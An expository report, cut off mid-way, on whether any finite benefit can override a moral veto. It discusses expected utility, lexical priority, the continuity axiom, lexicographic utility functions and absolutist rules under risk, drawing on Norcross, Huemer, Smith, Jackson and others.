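# Can Any Finite Amount of Value Override a Veto?

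## What a veto is and when value could override it

In ethics, decision theory and social choice, a veto is a consideration, or one party's refusal, that rules out an option before anyone weighs its benefits. A ban on torture is a veto if no benefit could ever justify torture. So is a patient's refusal of surgery, if the surgeon may not operate however much the operation would help. Utility theory, the standard formal account of rational choice, assigns a number to every gain and loss and selects the option with the best total. Much of the dispute over whether vetoes are compatible with utility theory is about overriding, that is, whether enough ordinary benefit can make a vetoed option permissible, or even best.

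The usual example sets one death against many headaches. In *Comparing Harms*, Alastair Norcross (1997) imagines a vast number of people with fairly minor headaches. The headaches will last another hour unless someone kills an innocent person, which would end them at once. Norcross argues that consequentialists, who judge acts by the value of their outcomes, have good reason to accept that some finite number of headaches makes the killing permissible. Many people think no number would. In *How to Model Lexical Priority*, Martin Smith reports that Judith Thomson called the opposing principle, lives over headaches, "obviously true". Smith suspects that the principle owes some of its prominence to Norcross's attacks on it.

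In *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, Michael Huemer (2010) uses a choice between two options to test theories on which some reasons outrank others. One option brings *b* units of ordinary benefit for certain, together with a probability *p* of the vetoed event, meaning the outcome or kind of act that the veto targets. The other brings neither. This report calls this choice the standard case. Norcross's example is the extreme version, in which the vetoed event is a death, *p* is 1 and *b* counts headaches relieved. In everyday versions *p* is tiny, as when Smith describes a short drive to the pharmacy to buy painkillers for a friend, with perhaps a 1 in 100 million chance that the drive kills someone.

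The question is whether, for a given veto and a given *p*, some finite *b* would make the option permissible. One such value is enough for the answer to be yes, even if it runs to trillions of headaches. Anyone who answers no is therefore making a claim about every finite *b*, including values that nobody will ever face, and can't defend the veto by arguing that real benefits are seldom large enough to override it.

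### Utility, probability and aggregation

An option is something an agent can choose, and an outcome is one way things might turn out after she chooses it. A utility is a number that represents how good an outcome is. Decision theorists usually set these numbers by asking about gambles, as in a holiday example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015). Someone prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. Let Amsterdam have utility 0 and Cardiff utility 1. If she finds Bangkok exactly as good as a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok has utility 3/4.

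That figure is also the lottery's expected utility, the average of its possible outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities (here 1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1). According to expected utility theory, an agent should choose an option with the highest expected utility. If several options tie, she may choose any of them.

The zero and the unit of the scale are arbitrary. If we set Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5, Bangkok moves to 4, but it is still three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff, and the traveller's preferences are the same. Ratios between differences in utility are therefore meaningful, even though the individual numbers are not.

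Aggregation means combining gains and losses, of one person or of many, into one score or ranking. Within a single life this is fairly natural. Across lives it needs an extra assumption, because two people can rank every holiday and every lottery the same way even if one would love a trip to Cardiff and the other would find it merely the least bad option. Their preferences alone do not show whose trip matters more. Smith addresses this by giving expected utility theory a moral reading, in which utilities measure the objective value of outcomes, probabilities reflect the agent's evidence, and the permissible options are those with the highest expected utility. It then makes sense to add up the headaches of a million strangers, though not everyone will accept this. Knutsson (2016), an overview of the philosophical literature on superior and inferior values, doubts that values sum across individuals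 at all.

### Why a finite cost gives way

Suppose that each unit of benefit adds the same positive amount of utility, *u*, and that the vetoed event subtracts a finite amount, *D*. Score the alternative, which brings neither, at zero. The expected utility of the option is then

*bu* − *pD*,

which is above zero exactly when *b* is greater than *pD*/*u*. If the vetoed event is certain, *p* is 1 and the threshold is *D*/*u*. Since *p* can never exceed 1, any number of units above *D*/*u* overrides the veto at every probability.

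Suppose a death is a million times as bad as a headache. Relieving 1,000,001 headaches then outweighs a certain death. If the drive to the pharmacy carries a 1 in 100 million risk of death, the expected loss is a million headaches times that risk, or one hundredth of a headache, so curing a single headache justifies the trip. Someone who thinks a death is a trillion times as bad as a headache has a higher threshold, and she reaches the same verdict on the drive only if the risk is lower, but relieving enough headaches still outweighs a death. Changing the scale of measurement doesn't remove the threshold, because *D* and *u* are both differences in utility and their ratio is the same on every scale.

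To deny that value can override the veto, one has to reject some part of this derivation. There are four places to do it.

- The cost *D* is infinite, so no finite number of headaches adds up to it. Expected utility theory in its usual form leaves no room for this. Its utilities are real numbers, which means, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) puts it, that "no consequence is of infinite value, and all consequences are comparable".
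- Added units count for less and less. If each further headache matters half as much as the one before, no number of them ever matters twice as much as the first, and a death can cost more than that. The price, Smith points out, is that the same pain counts differently depending on whose it is.
- Value does not lie on one scale. Deaths might belong to a higher rank than headaches, so that headaches matter only when the options tie on deaths, or there might be no fact about how the two compare.
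- The veto is not a quantity of value in the first place. Perhaps enough headaches really are worse, in total, than one death, and killing someone to stop them is wrong anyway.

Norcross's opening argument is looser than the derivation and leaves a gap. He assumes that the two worlds are comparable and that more headaches are worse than fewer, and he finds it reasonable to suppose that a vast number of headaches could be worse than a death. But both assumptions can hold even if each headache matters half as much as the one before, in which case the total never becomes as bad as the death. Adding the premise that each headache contributes the same amount, or at least that the total does not level off, closes the gap.

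A later article, *Great harms from small benefits grow* (Norcross 1998), gives an argument that does not use *D* and *u*. Norcross starts from two judgments about risk that he expects most people to share. The first is that it is better for one person to die than for five million people each to run a one-in-a-million risk of dying, since that risk can be expected to kill five. The second is that it is better for five million people each to run that risk than for all of them to have a moderate headache for a day. Together, these judgments imply that one death is better than five million such headaches.

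This is a strong argument against anyone who holds both judgments, and many people who take pills or drive to pharmacies seem to hold the second. The first is easier to reject because it depends on counting five million small risks, each to a different person, as five deaths. Someone who considers only what each individual stands to lose might prefer to spread the risk across many people rather than let one person die for certain. The argument also concerns only what is better or worse, so it leaves open whether anyone may do the killing.

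### Rankings, rules and refusals

"Veto" may refer to a ranking of values, a rule about which acts are permitted, or a party's power to refuse. These often occur together, but one can exist without the others, and the *D*/*u* argument bears on each differently.

On the standard reading, as Huemer presents it, John Stuart Mill ranked intellectual pleasures above merely sensory ones, whatever the quantity. The usual name for such a ranking, "lexical", comes from John Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, first published in 1971. Rawls shortened it from "lexicographical", which he found too cumbersome. A dictionary orders words by their second letter only if their first letters are the same. Likewise, under lexical priority a lower consideration counts only when the options tie on the higher one. Rawls put equal liberty before the principle for social and economic inequalities, so that no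 gain in wealth could justify a loss of equal liberty. He thought a top-ranked principle must make limited demands that a society can meet, because otherwise the principles below it would never apply. He conceded that a lexical order cannot in general be strictly correct, and offered it as an approximation that might hold under special conditions.

Rankings also vary in strength. Knutsson distinguishes a strong form, on which any amount of the greater evil is worse than any amount of the lesser, from a weak form, on which this holds only once the amount of the greater evil is large enough. Someone with the weak view could accept that enough headaches outweigh one death but deny that any number could outweigh a massacre, so their answer to the question about *b* depends on how large the vetoed event is.

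Ranking one evil as the worst does not forbid anyone to bring it about. A consequentialist who believes that one death is worse than any number of headaches will never kill to cure headaches. But if killing one innocent person is the only way to save two others, her ranking favours the killing, because two deaths are worse than one. Rawls's priority of liberty works similarly. Basic liberties "can be restricted only for the sake of liberty", in the wording reproduced by Pomona College's *Rawls's Principles of Justice*. This permits a less extensive liberty if it strengthens the total system of liberty that everyone shares.

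Robert Nozick, the American libertarian, claims on the first page of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that everyone has rights, and that there are things no other person or group may do to them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* illustrates the claim with a case in which A can stop W from killing X, Y and Z only by killing B. B's death may in some sense be less bad than the other three deaths, but A still may not kill B. Nozick called this kind of rule a side constraint. It forbids some of A's options and does not give A the goal of minimising killings. He contrasted side constraints with a "utilitarianism of rights" (quoted in a University at Buffalo course module), under which A should kill B to minimise the number of violations.

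So a rule can hold even where breaking it would produce the better outcome. Norcross grants this for the headaches too. An opponent of consequentialism might agree that the world with the death and without the headaches is better, but still hold that nobody may kill to bring it about. She can accept every line of the *D*/*u* derivation as an account of value and reject only the step from "better" to "permissible". Nozick himself left room for an exception where respecting rights would lead to "catastrophic moral horror". If rights do give way there, some finite amount of averted harm overrides them.

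The most famous absolute rule is the one against lying. Immanuel Kant defended it in his 1797 essay *On a Supposed Right to Tell Lies from Benevolent Motives*, a reply to the French writer Benjamin Constant. Constant had attacked the view that it would be a crime to lie to a murderer who asks whether the friend he is pursuing is in one's house. Kant replied that if one cannot avoid answering, truthfulness is a duty "not to be limited by any expediency", and that a man who asks for time to consider possible exceptions is already a potential liar. Kant never weighs the friend's death against the lie. He says that if a truthful answer harms the friend, it does so only by accident, whereas a lie wrongs mankind in general by undermining the trust that contracts rest on. He does rank wrongs to some extent, since he calls this general wrong much worse than an injustice to any one individual.

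It is uncertain how much the essay reveals about Kant's ethics. Cambridge University Press' *Bidding farewell to Kant's murderer at the door* (2025) places the essay in the philosophy of law and traces its argument about contracts to a pamphlet that Michaelis published in Göttingen in 1750. Writers have also proposed absolute rules for the law. Smith cites Thomas Starkie, who held in 1824 that no number of convictions of the guilty could justify deliberately convicting one innocent person, and Huemer attributes a similar rule about punishment to Elizabeth Anscombe.

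Unlike a ranking or a rule, a power to refuse belongs to someone, who can give it up. Everyone has a right not to be punched in the nose, and a boxer waives that right by agreeing to a match. Only the boxer can lift this veto, and his consent does so even though the punch hurts just as much and no benefit has outweighed the pain. Nobody can waive Kant's ban on lying, because on his account a lie wrongs mankind at large.

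A refusal can also block an option that is good for the person who refuses. Nozick strongly opposed paternalism, and a right that excludes paternalism has to protect a person's choices even when they leave her worse off. The surgeon may therefore have to respect the decision of the patient who turns down surgery, even though all *b* units of benefit would go to that patient.

Whether large enough benefits can override a refusal depends on the kind of right behind it. Under what lawyers call a liability rule, others may go ahead without the holder's consent as long as they compensate her for the loss. That compensation is finite, so an option with large enough benefits can cover it. Under a property rule, they need her consent even if they offer full compensation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds both rules in Nozick. His chapter on risk treats rights as claims to compensation,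 except where compensation is impossible or very difficult, as it is for killing. In his chapter on distributive justice, he returns to property rules, under which taking the fruits of someone's labour without consent is wrong whatever the taker pays.

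## Ranking the veto above all ordinary value

Making the disvalue of a death, *D*, infinite protects the veto when the death is certain. But when the death is only possible, it fails to distinguish small risks from large ones, because any positive probability times infinity is still infinity.

Smith illustrates the problem with a doctor whose patient will die without treatment. Three medicines would each cure the disease, but their probabilities of causing a fatal reaction are 0.2, 0.01 and 0.00000001. The doctor should obviously give the third. But if a death has infinite disutility, all three medicines have an expected utility of minus infinity, and so does giving the patient nothing. Expected utility theory permits any option that ties for best, so the doctor may choose any of the four, including letting the patient die.

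Treating a death as infinitely bad also fails when nothing is uncertain. Two deaths can't be worse than one, because one is already infinitely bad. A theorist could give two deaths a larger infinity, but then two deaths would be infinitely worse than one, just as one death is infinitely worse than a headache, and a one-in-a-billion chance of two deaths would be worse than one certain death.

### The axiom that an absolute veto breaks

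John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory, proved in the 1940s that expected utility theory follows from four axioms about preferences between gambles. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, give them in a modern form, which counts a certain outcome as a gamble with one possible result. In words, they are:

- Completeness: of any two gambles, one is at least as good as the other.
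- Transitivity: if one gamble is at least as good as a second, and the second is at least as good as a third, then the first is at least as good as the third.
- Independence: suppose a biased coin gives you a fixed prize on heads and a gamble on tails. Swapping the gamble on tails for a better one makes the whole package better, whatever the prize on heads.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

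If someone's preferences satisfy all four axioms, we can assign every outcome a finite utility so that she always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. Conversely, anyone who ranks gambles by expected utility, with every utility finite, satisfies all four axioms.

An absolute veto violates continuity in the standard case. Let A be the relief of *b* headaches with nobody killed, B no relief and no death, and C the same relief as in A but with a death. The option in the standard case is then a gamble between A and C, with probability *p* of getting C. Under an absolute veto, this gamble is better than B when *p* is zero and worse than B whenever *p* is above zero. Continuity requires some value of *p* at which the gamble and B are equally good, but no such value exists.

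Continuity therefore implies that any benefit, even preventing one headache, outweighs a small enough risk of death. This only partly answers the question about *b*, because continuity does not imply that enough headaches outweigh a certain death. The total badness of headaches might level off before it reaches that of a death. Someone who objects only to deaths that are certain to happen can therefore keep all four axioms, provided that she accepts small enough risks. If her veto covers every probability above zero, she has to give up continuity.

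### Utilities with more than one entry

Von Neumann and Morgenstern mentioned the possibility of a lexicographic theory, and Nakamura credits Melvin Hausner with the first developed version, in 1954. Hausner kept completeness, transitivity and independence but dropped continuity. He found that people who satisfy the remaining axioms still rank gambles by expected utility, except that each outcome has a list of numbers instead of a single number. To find a gamble's expected utility, we average the first entries of its possible outcomes, then the second entries, and so on. The better of two gambles is the one with the higher number at the first entry where they differ, regardless of later entries.

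Following Smith, let a death have the utility (−1, 0) and a headache (0, −1). A million headaches come to (0, −1,000,000), which still ranks above a death because 0 is greater than −1. Two deaths come to (−2, 0) and are worse than one. The doctor's options, which an infinite cost could not tell apart, now fall into the right order:

| Option | Risk of death | Expected utility if a death costs infinity | Expected utility as a pair |
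|---|---|---|---|
| No medicine | 1 | −∞ | (−1, 0) |
| First medicine | 0.2 | −∞ | (−0.2, 0) |
| Second medicine | 0.01 | −∞ | (−0.01, 0) |
| Third medicine | 0.00000001 | −∞ | (−0.00000001, 0) |

The second entry determines the choice when the risks are the same. If two medicines each carried a 0.01 risk and one also caused a headache, their expected utilities would be (−0.01, 0) and (−0.01, −1), and the doctor should choose the one without the headache.

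In the standard case the option scores (−*p*, *b*), counting each unit of benefit as 1, and the alternative scores (0, 0). If *p* is above zero, the option ranks lower because of its first entry, however large the finite benefit *b* is. If *p* is zero, the option ranks higher whenever *b* is positive. Independence holds because mixing two options with the same third one, in the same proportions, shrinks the gap between them by the same factor at every entry, which preserves their order.

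Smith prefers to read the pairs as meaning that a headache matters morally only once the agent has taken appropriate precautions against loss of life, rather than that a death is infinitely worse than a headache. There is also a technical reason not to ask how many headaches a death is worth. Adding a multiple of the first entry to the second leaves every ranking unchanged, since the second entry counts only between options that tie on the first. A death with utility (−1, 0) could just as well have (−1, −500) or (−1, 500), because the 0 is a convention, like the zero on an ordinary utility scale.

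Putting life above everything else doesn't settle what the first entry should count, and the choice can change which option ranks higher. In Smith's pairs, the first entry of an option is minus the expected number of deaths. Shakerinava and colleagues study a single "infinitely bad" outcome, which gets (−1, 0), while each safe outcome gets (0, *u*), where *u* is its ordinary utility. The first entry of an option is then minus the probability of the bad outcome. If the first entry counts expected deaths, one certain death scores −1 and a 1% chance of 200 deaths scores −2, so the certain death is better. If the bad outcome is that anyone dies at all, they score −1 and −0.01, so the 1% chance is better.

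Economists have used the same structure for money. Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel (1989), in *An Overview of Lexicographic Choice Under Uncertainty*, describe John Chipman's model of an investor who fears ruin. Bankruptcy gets 0 in the first entry and every positive level of wealth gets 1, while the second entry rises with wealth. The investor minimises the probability of ruin and compares expected wealth only among equally safe portfolios, so she would give up any gain in expected wealth to cut her risk of ruin from 1% to 0.9%.

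Blume and colleagues also sketch a proof of the theorem, following one of Peter Fishburn's, that shows where the levels come from. Suppose there are *n* possible outcomes. A gamble is a set of *n* probabilities that add up to 1, so we can draw it as a point in a space of *n* − 1 dimensions. Whenever one gamble is better than another, we draw an arrow from the worse to the better. Because of independence and transitivity, no combination of these arrows cancels out. So there is a flat surface through the origin with every arrow either in it or on the same side of it, and at least one arrow off it. The direction at right angles to this surface gives the first utility function, which rises along every arrow that leaves the surface. Arrows within the surface connect gambles that tie on that function. Repeating the step for these arrows gives the second function, and so on. Each round removes at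 least one dimension, so there are at most *n* − 1 levels. If continuity holds, one level is enough.

Fishburn's *A Study of Lexicographic Expected Utility* (1971) derives the hierarchy differently, by sorting the intervals between better and worse gambles into classes that account for its levels. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2017), in *Representation of strongly independent preorders by vector-valued functions*, drop completeness as well as continuity and still obtain a lexicographic representation, though a more complicated one. Most of expected utility theory therefore survives without continuity, but the single scale does not.

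### Why one number cannot do the job

In general, no choice of numbers can combine each pair into one utility, at least with ordinary real numbers. Shi, Wang and Zhang (2020), in *On the Utility Function Representability of Lexicographic Preferences*, trace the result to the economist Gerard Debreu in 1954. Dean proves it in a few lines in his lecture notes, *Utility Maximization 2*.

Let *x* and *y* be two quantities, each of which can be any real number. More of each is better, and *x* has lexical priority over *y*. Suppose some function *U* assigns a real number to every pair, with higher numbers for better pairs.

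1. For any *x*, the pair (*x*, 2) is better than (*x*, 1). So *U*(*x*, 2) is greater than *U*(*x*, 1), and there is a gap between the two numbers.
2. If *z* is greater than *x*, then (*z*, 1) is better than (*x*, 2). So the gap that belongs to *z* lies entirely above the gap that belongs to *x*, and no two gaps overlap.
3. Every gap on the number line contains a rational number, meaning a fraction of whole numbers. Pick one from each gap. Since the gaps don't overlap, each value of *x* now has a rational number that it shares with no other value.
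4. Mathematicians can arrange the rational numbers in a list, with a first, a second, a third and so on, but no such list can include all the real numbers. There are too few rationals to go round, so *U* cannot exist.

The argument does not require *U* to be an expected utility, or even to change smoothly. It uses only two values of *y*, so the higher-ranked quantity causes the difficulty. Shi and colleagues prove that a lexicographic order has a real-valued utility function if and only if every quantity except the lowest-ranked takes only countably many values.

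This leaves an opening for the veto. People die in whole numbers, so under certainty a single score is available if the badness of headaches stays within a bound. Let *d* be the number of deaths and *n* the number of headaches, and score each outcome as

−*d* − *n*/(*n* + 1).

The fraction grows with every headache but never reaches 1. One death alone scores −1, and any number of headaches without a death scores higher. One death with a trillion headaches scores higher than two deaths with none. So the formula reproduces the lexicographic ranking of outcomes exactly. Shi and colleagues show that a similar trick works even if the higher quantity can be any fraction. They list its values and assign each a gap on the number line, making the gaps shrink fast enough that their total width stays below 1. Then they fit the whole scale of the lower quantity into each gap.

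But these scores give the wrong answers when we use them to calculate expected utilities. A headache that is sure to happen scores −1/2, while a 10% risk of killing someone scores −0.1. The agent should therefore accept the 10% risk to spare a friend one headache. Weighting each death a billion times more heavily lowers the acceptable risk to one in two billion, but no finite weight lowers it to zero.

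Using a function other than an average of the outcomes' scores doesn't solve the problem for gambles. As Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2005) point out in *Value and Unacceptable Risk*, even if an outcome can score only 1 or 0 on the higher dimension, a gamble's expected value on that dimension can be anything in between. The first entry is then in effect a probability, and the proof above applies with the probability of survival as *x*. For each probability, the scale would need a gap between the gamble with a headache and the gamble without one, and there are again more probabilities than there can be gaps. A yes-or-no veto can therefore fit on one scale when people choose between outcomes, but not when they choose between gambles with arbitrary probabilities.

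The obstacle depends on using real numbers, and Rizza (2015) proves that lexicographic orders do have utility functions in larger number systems. Let ω be a number greater than every real number, in a system with the usual rules of arithmetic, and let the badness of a death be ω. Multiplying ∞ by a positive number leaves it unchanged, but 0.2ω is greater than 0.01ω, and 2ω is greater than ω. The doctor's medicines therefore come out in the right order and two deaths are worse than one, but no finite number of headaches adds up to any positive fraction of ω. Treating a death as infinitely bad fails because of the arithmetic of ∞, and using ω instead gives the same ranking as the pairs.

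### Whether rationality requires continuity

Nothing so far makes the lexicographic ranking incoherent. It violates continuity, one of the four axioms, and whether that is a fault depends on how well justified that axiom is. Blume and colleagues report the suspicion that economists adopted continuity more for mathematical convenience than because people's choices obey it.

Many people reject continuity because of examples. In *Continuity and Catastrophic Risk*, Stefánsson imagines a social planner choosing between a fantastic future for certain and a gamble. The gamble leads either to the same future with one person living an extra minute of happy life, or to an existential catastrophe such as premature extinction. Continuity implies that, at some odds, the gamble is exactly as good as the certain future. Someone who worries about extinction may well refuse the gamble at any odds.

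Defenders of the axiom reply that we take such gambles all the time. We walk back across the street for a dropped £5 note, at some risk of being hit by a car, and some of us drive without a seat belt. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz think that people's willingness to run small risks of disaster for small gains doesn't make it unreasonable to refuse such gambles, whereas an axiom of rationality would have to imply that refusing is irrational.

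Arrhenius and Rabinowicz take more seriously an objection they owe to Magnus Jiborn. A person who keeps refusing to take a tiny risk to gain a dollar may forgo a very large sum, even though all those risks together would still have been very small. They answer that a decision that is reasonable in a single case may be an instance of an unreasonable general policy. I doubt that someone who ranks by pairs can use this answer, because her ranking is a general policy. She would also refuse all the dollars and all the risks if they were offered in one package. She is consistent, but she can't blame the lost fortune on an unfortunate run of separate decisions.

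Larry Temkin finds it intuitive that continuity fails in extreme cases, but has argued that this intuition conflicts with accepting the axiom in easy cases. His argument uses a series of possible incomes that starts above $1 million a year and falls by one dollar at each step until it reaches zero. Continuity seems harmless between neighbouring incomes, since a good enough chance of gaining a dollar makes up for a small risk of losing one. Temkin claimed that these judgments, together with two other axioms, imply that a chance of one extra dollar can make up for a risk of losing everything. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz found that the original proof assumed expected utility theory, which already includes continuity, and they supplied a better proof.

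Suppose five outcomes, *a* to *e*, run from best to worst, and each middle outcome is exactly as good as an even gamble between its two neighbours. Then *b* is as good as a coin toss between *a* and *c*, *c* is as good as one between *b* and *d*, and *d* is as good as one between *c* and *e*. If we replace *c* with its coin toss, and then *d* with its own, *b* is as good as a compound gamble that can turn out no better than *a* and has a one-in-eight chance of ending in *e*. A longer series makes the chance of the worst outcome smaller, but never zero.

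Stefánsson reports that Karsten Jensen, in *Unacceptable risks and the continuity axiom* (2012), later derived the full axiom from similar premises. The argument does not apply to deaths and headaches if the only steps are extra headaches, because adding headaches never leads to a death. For a quantity such as income, anyone who wants a veto to cover the bottom of the scale has to find a step at which continuity fails. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz suggest that it fails where outcomes change from satisfactory to unsatisfactory, even if nobody can locate that point precisely.

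The examples against continuity are limited because the gains in them are tiny. Refusing to risk extinction for one minute of happiness is much easier to defend than refusing to risk it for any improvement at all, which is what an absolute veto requires. Stefánsson describes an intermediate position using ten outcomes ranked from worst to best, of which only the first is a catastrophe. A planner might refuse every gamble that risks the catastrophe to move from the ninth outcome to the tenth, yet give up the third outcome for some gamble between the tenth and the catastrophe. Stefánsson finds it too extreme to refuse such risks however large the improvement.

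This middle position is unstable if independence holds. If continuity also applies among the nine outcomes that aren't catastrophic, the ninth is as good as some gamble between the tenth and the third. The planner regards the third as equal to some gamble between the tenth and the catastrophe, and independence lets her replace the third with that gamble. The ninth outcome is then equal to a gamble between the tenth and the catastrophe, which she refused. Under these assumptions, she must either reject the risk of catastrophe for every gain or accept some risk of it for even the smallest gain.

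Stefánsson avoids the dilemma by rejecting independence, a principle with well-known critics. In an example that Arrhenius and Rabinowicz build on the economist Maurice Allais's work, someone values a sure $1,000 as highly as a 90% chance of $3,000. But if a coin toss could leave her with nothing whichever she chooses, she prefers the chance of $3,000, since she can't be safe anyway. Her preferences seem reasonable, but they violate independence.

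The remaining argument for continuity is that an agent who violates it can be exploited. A money pump is a series of trades that leaves an agent worse off for certain, even though she prefers to make each one. If she prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, a trader can charge her a little for each swap until she holds what she started with, minus the fees. In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), Johan Gustafsson finds compelling arguments of this kind for completeness, transitivity and independence, but only a weaker one for continuity.

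Suppose someone prefers two candy bars to one but won't accept any risk of sudden death to get the second. She now has two bars and a one-in-a-trillion chance of sudden death, and a trader offers to remove the risk for a small piece of chocolate. She accepts. She would give up the same piece to remove a risk a trillion times smaller, or any smaller risk, so the trader can get a fixed amount of chocolate for an arbitrarily small change.

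However small Gustafsson makes the change in the odds, it still rids the agent of a risk she cared about, so she has not suffered a sure loss. To show that she is irrational, he needs a further principle that forbids paying a fixed amount for an arbitrarily small change in the odds. He grants that this principle may be less plausible than the ban on sure losses, and that infinite differences in preference might justify such payments. He also cites a rule that compares gambles by their chances of the worst outcome, then of the next worst, and so on. The rule satisfies completeness, transitivity and independence but violates continuity, and no money pump can inflict a sure loss on someone who follows it.

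Planning over time doesn't reveal a fault in the absolute veto either. Shakerinava and colleagues extend the lexicographic theory to sequences of decisions and prove that, under mild conditions, a single plan is best from every starting point and never requires the agent to randomise, just as in the ordinary theory. Arguments from consistency therefore don't rule out the absolute veto. Gustafsson can still object that it is fanatical, because its holder would give up any finite amount of ordinary good to remove a risk of death, however small.

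## What a top-ranked veto requires under risk

The ranking by pairs rejects the option in the standard case at every *p* above zero, but someone who puts lives over headaches need not go that far. Huemer defines lexical priority as a claim about certainty: if an agent knows for certain that an act goes against the higher reason, no amount of the lesser good can justify it. What she should do when she merely suspects this is a further question. Frank Jackson and Michael Smith, in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006), argue that absolutists have no acceptable answer to it, and Huemer extends the argument to lexical priority in general. (Michael Smith is not the Martin Smith who described the doctor's three medicines.)

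Their argument has five premises when applied to the standard case. A veto "holds" at a given *p* if no finite *b* would make the option permissible.

1. An absolute veto holds when *p* is 1.
2. With everything else about the case fixed, it holds either at every *p* above 0, or only at *p* = 1, or only above a risk threshold *t* somewhere in between.
3. If it holds at every *p* above 0, it forbids nearly everything people do.
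4. If it holds only at *p* = 1, it never applies to a real choice.
5. If it holds only above *t*, it permits each of two unrelated acts but forbids doing both.

Jackson, Smith and Huemer find all three results unacceptable and conclude that we should give up absolute vetoes.

The second premise covers every possibility, as long as a veto that holds at one probability also holds at all higher ones. It allows different answers for different vetoes, so the threshold could be lower for killing than for breaking a promise.

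The first premise must be stated carefully, because nearly every moral theory forbids something absolutely. Even classical utilitarianism forbids any act that fails to maximise utility. Lee-Stronach's *Morality, Uncertainty* quotes Jackson and Smith, who set such theories aside on the grounds that whether an act fails to maximise utility depends on what else the agent could have done, while the acts that Kant and the Catholic tradition prohibit are wrong whatever the alternatives.

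Perhaps few philosophers hold such a view. In *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, Tarsney reports a complaint by Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch that "hardly any (secular) contemporary deontologist is an absolutist". Huemer counts Anscombe, Alan Donagan and Alan Gewirth among the absolutists, and thinks Nozick is probably one too.

### A veto on any risk

Suppose the veto holds at every probability *p* above zero. Huemer's example is a veto on breaking promises. Whatever an agent does this afternoon, there is some chance that she once promised not to do it and has forgotten. The veto therefore forbids everything, including staying at home. A veto on punishing the innocent would close the criminal courts, because no trial establishes guilt with certainty. Even if doing nothing were perfectly safe, demanding such safety would be excessive, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of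 Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, since people may drive a friend to the airport despite the small risk of killing a pedestrian.

The pairwise ranking avoids literal paralysis because it compares the options with each other. If every option carries some risk of a broken promise, the agent should choose the one with the smallest risk, however much other value is lost. The Stanford Encyclopedia calls this "implausibly fanatical".

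Huemer uses a case about charity to show how extreme the consequences can be. Derek Parfit suggested that the loss of one of the best things in life, such as Mozart's music, might outweigh any gain in lesser goods. Suppose a donor agrees and values new masterpieces as highly as existing ones. She can help many people whose lives are barely worth living, or she can pay an art school to search for talent. Almost anyone would have some chance, though often a vanishingly small one, of producing a masterpiece if trained and paid to try. Since the search could absorb all charitable money, she should conclude that none of it should go to the poor.

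The lower-ranked value also rarely affects the choice, because real options almost never tie exactly on the risk of death. Suppose a driver has two roads home, and her risk of killing someone is 1 in 100,000,000 on the first and 1 in 100,000,001 on the second. The veto requires her to take the second, even if only the first passes a pharmacy and a million people are waiting for painkillers.

In the comments on *VNM expected utility theory*, a LessWrong post by Academian (2010), Matt Simpson concludes that secondary preferences "may as well not exist". Another commenter, Liron, imagines an agent who has the lesser good in a wrapped box but would never spend effort opening it, because flapping its arms might do slightly more for the greater good.

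A third commenter suggests that noise could create ties, since differences in risk might be smaller than the errors in our estimates. Academian objects that an agent who could reduce those errors by thinking harder ought to do so before she turns to the lesser good. So the suggestion works only where something, such as a deadline, prevents her from improving her estimates.

Counting near-ties as ties can also make preferences cyclic. Suppose the agent ignores any difference in risk below 0.1 percentage points. Option A cures no headaches and carries no risk, B cures one headache at a risk of 0.06%, and C cures two at a risk of 0.12%. She prefers B to A and C to B, since the risks in each pair count as equal. But she prefers A to C, because their risks differ by 0.12 percentage points. A money pump could exploit these preferences. Lee-Stronach and Martin Smith propose a different remedy, leaving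 very small risks out of the calculation altogether, but it has its own problems.

### Intended harm

Defenders of absolute rules can try to keep the veto on any risk by limiting it to harm that the agent intends. They can then reject the third premise, that the veto would forbid nearly everything. The doctrine of double effect, in its absolutist form, forbids intentionally harming the innocent, whatever the benefits, but sometimes permits harm that the agent foresees only as a side effect of pursuing a good enough end. A pilot who attacks a military target may not know whether civilians will die, but he seems to know that he is not trying to kill them. The driver on her way to the pharmacy isn't trying to kill anyone either, so her *p* is zero.

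Jackson and Smith doubt that people can be certain of their own intentions. If unconscious intentions might exist and the agent might have one, *p* is above zero. Huemer thinks the defender could deal with this by restricting the veto to conscious intentions, but he finds a different objection more serious. Suppose it is sometimes permissible to harm a wrongdoer on purpose but never an innocent person, and an agent intends to harm a man who has probability *p* of being innocent. She may know exactly what she intends and still not know whether he is innocent. This again raises the question of which values of *p* are acceptable, and the possible answers are the same three.

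Limiting the veto to acts that are intentional under the description "harming someone innocent" doesn't avoid the question of probability. Huemer tests this limit with a standard example, a pilot who bombs a city to frighten the enemy into surrendering. Any reasonable version of the doctrine has to condemn this pilot. But he could reply that the inhabitants' innocence was no part of his reason for bombing them, since his plan would have worked just as well if they had all been combatants. To condemn him anyway, the defender has to say that it is wrong to harm people intentionally when one has good reason to believe them innocent, which again raises the question of how probable their innocence must be.

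The reply from intention therefore handles the drive to the pharmacy, where any death would be an accident. It doesn't help when the agent intends the harm and is unsure only whether the victim is innocent, as courts are whenever they punish someone.

### A veto only on certainty

A veto that holds only at *p* = 1 permits driving and criminal trials if the benefits are large enough. But because almost nothing has a probability of exactly 1, it also permits nearly everything else on the same terms, and the principle of an absolutist who adopted it would almost never apply.

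The required benefit need not jump suddenly at certainty. A theorist could require the option to cure at least 1,000*p*/(1 − *p*) headaches, where *p* is the risk. The minimum is then about 10 headaches at a risk of 1%, 1,000 at 50% and 999,000 at 99.9%, while at 100% no finite number is enough. Huemer allows for such a rule, noting that an absolutist can demand benefits much larger than the harms even where the veto doesn't hold. But under any rule of this kind, at every probability that people actually face, some finite *b* overrides the veto.

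### A threshold in between

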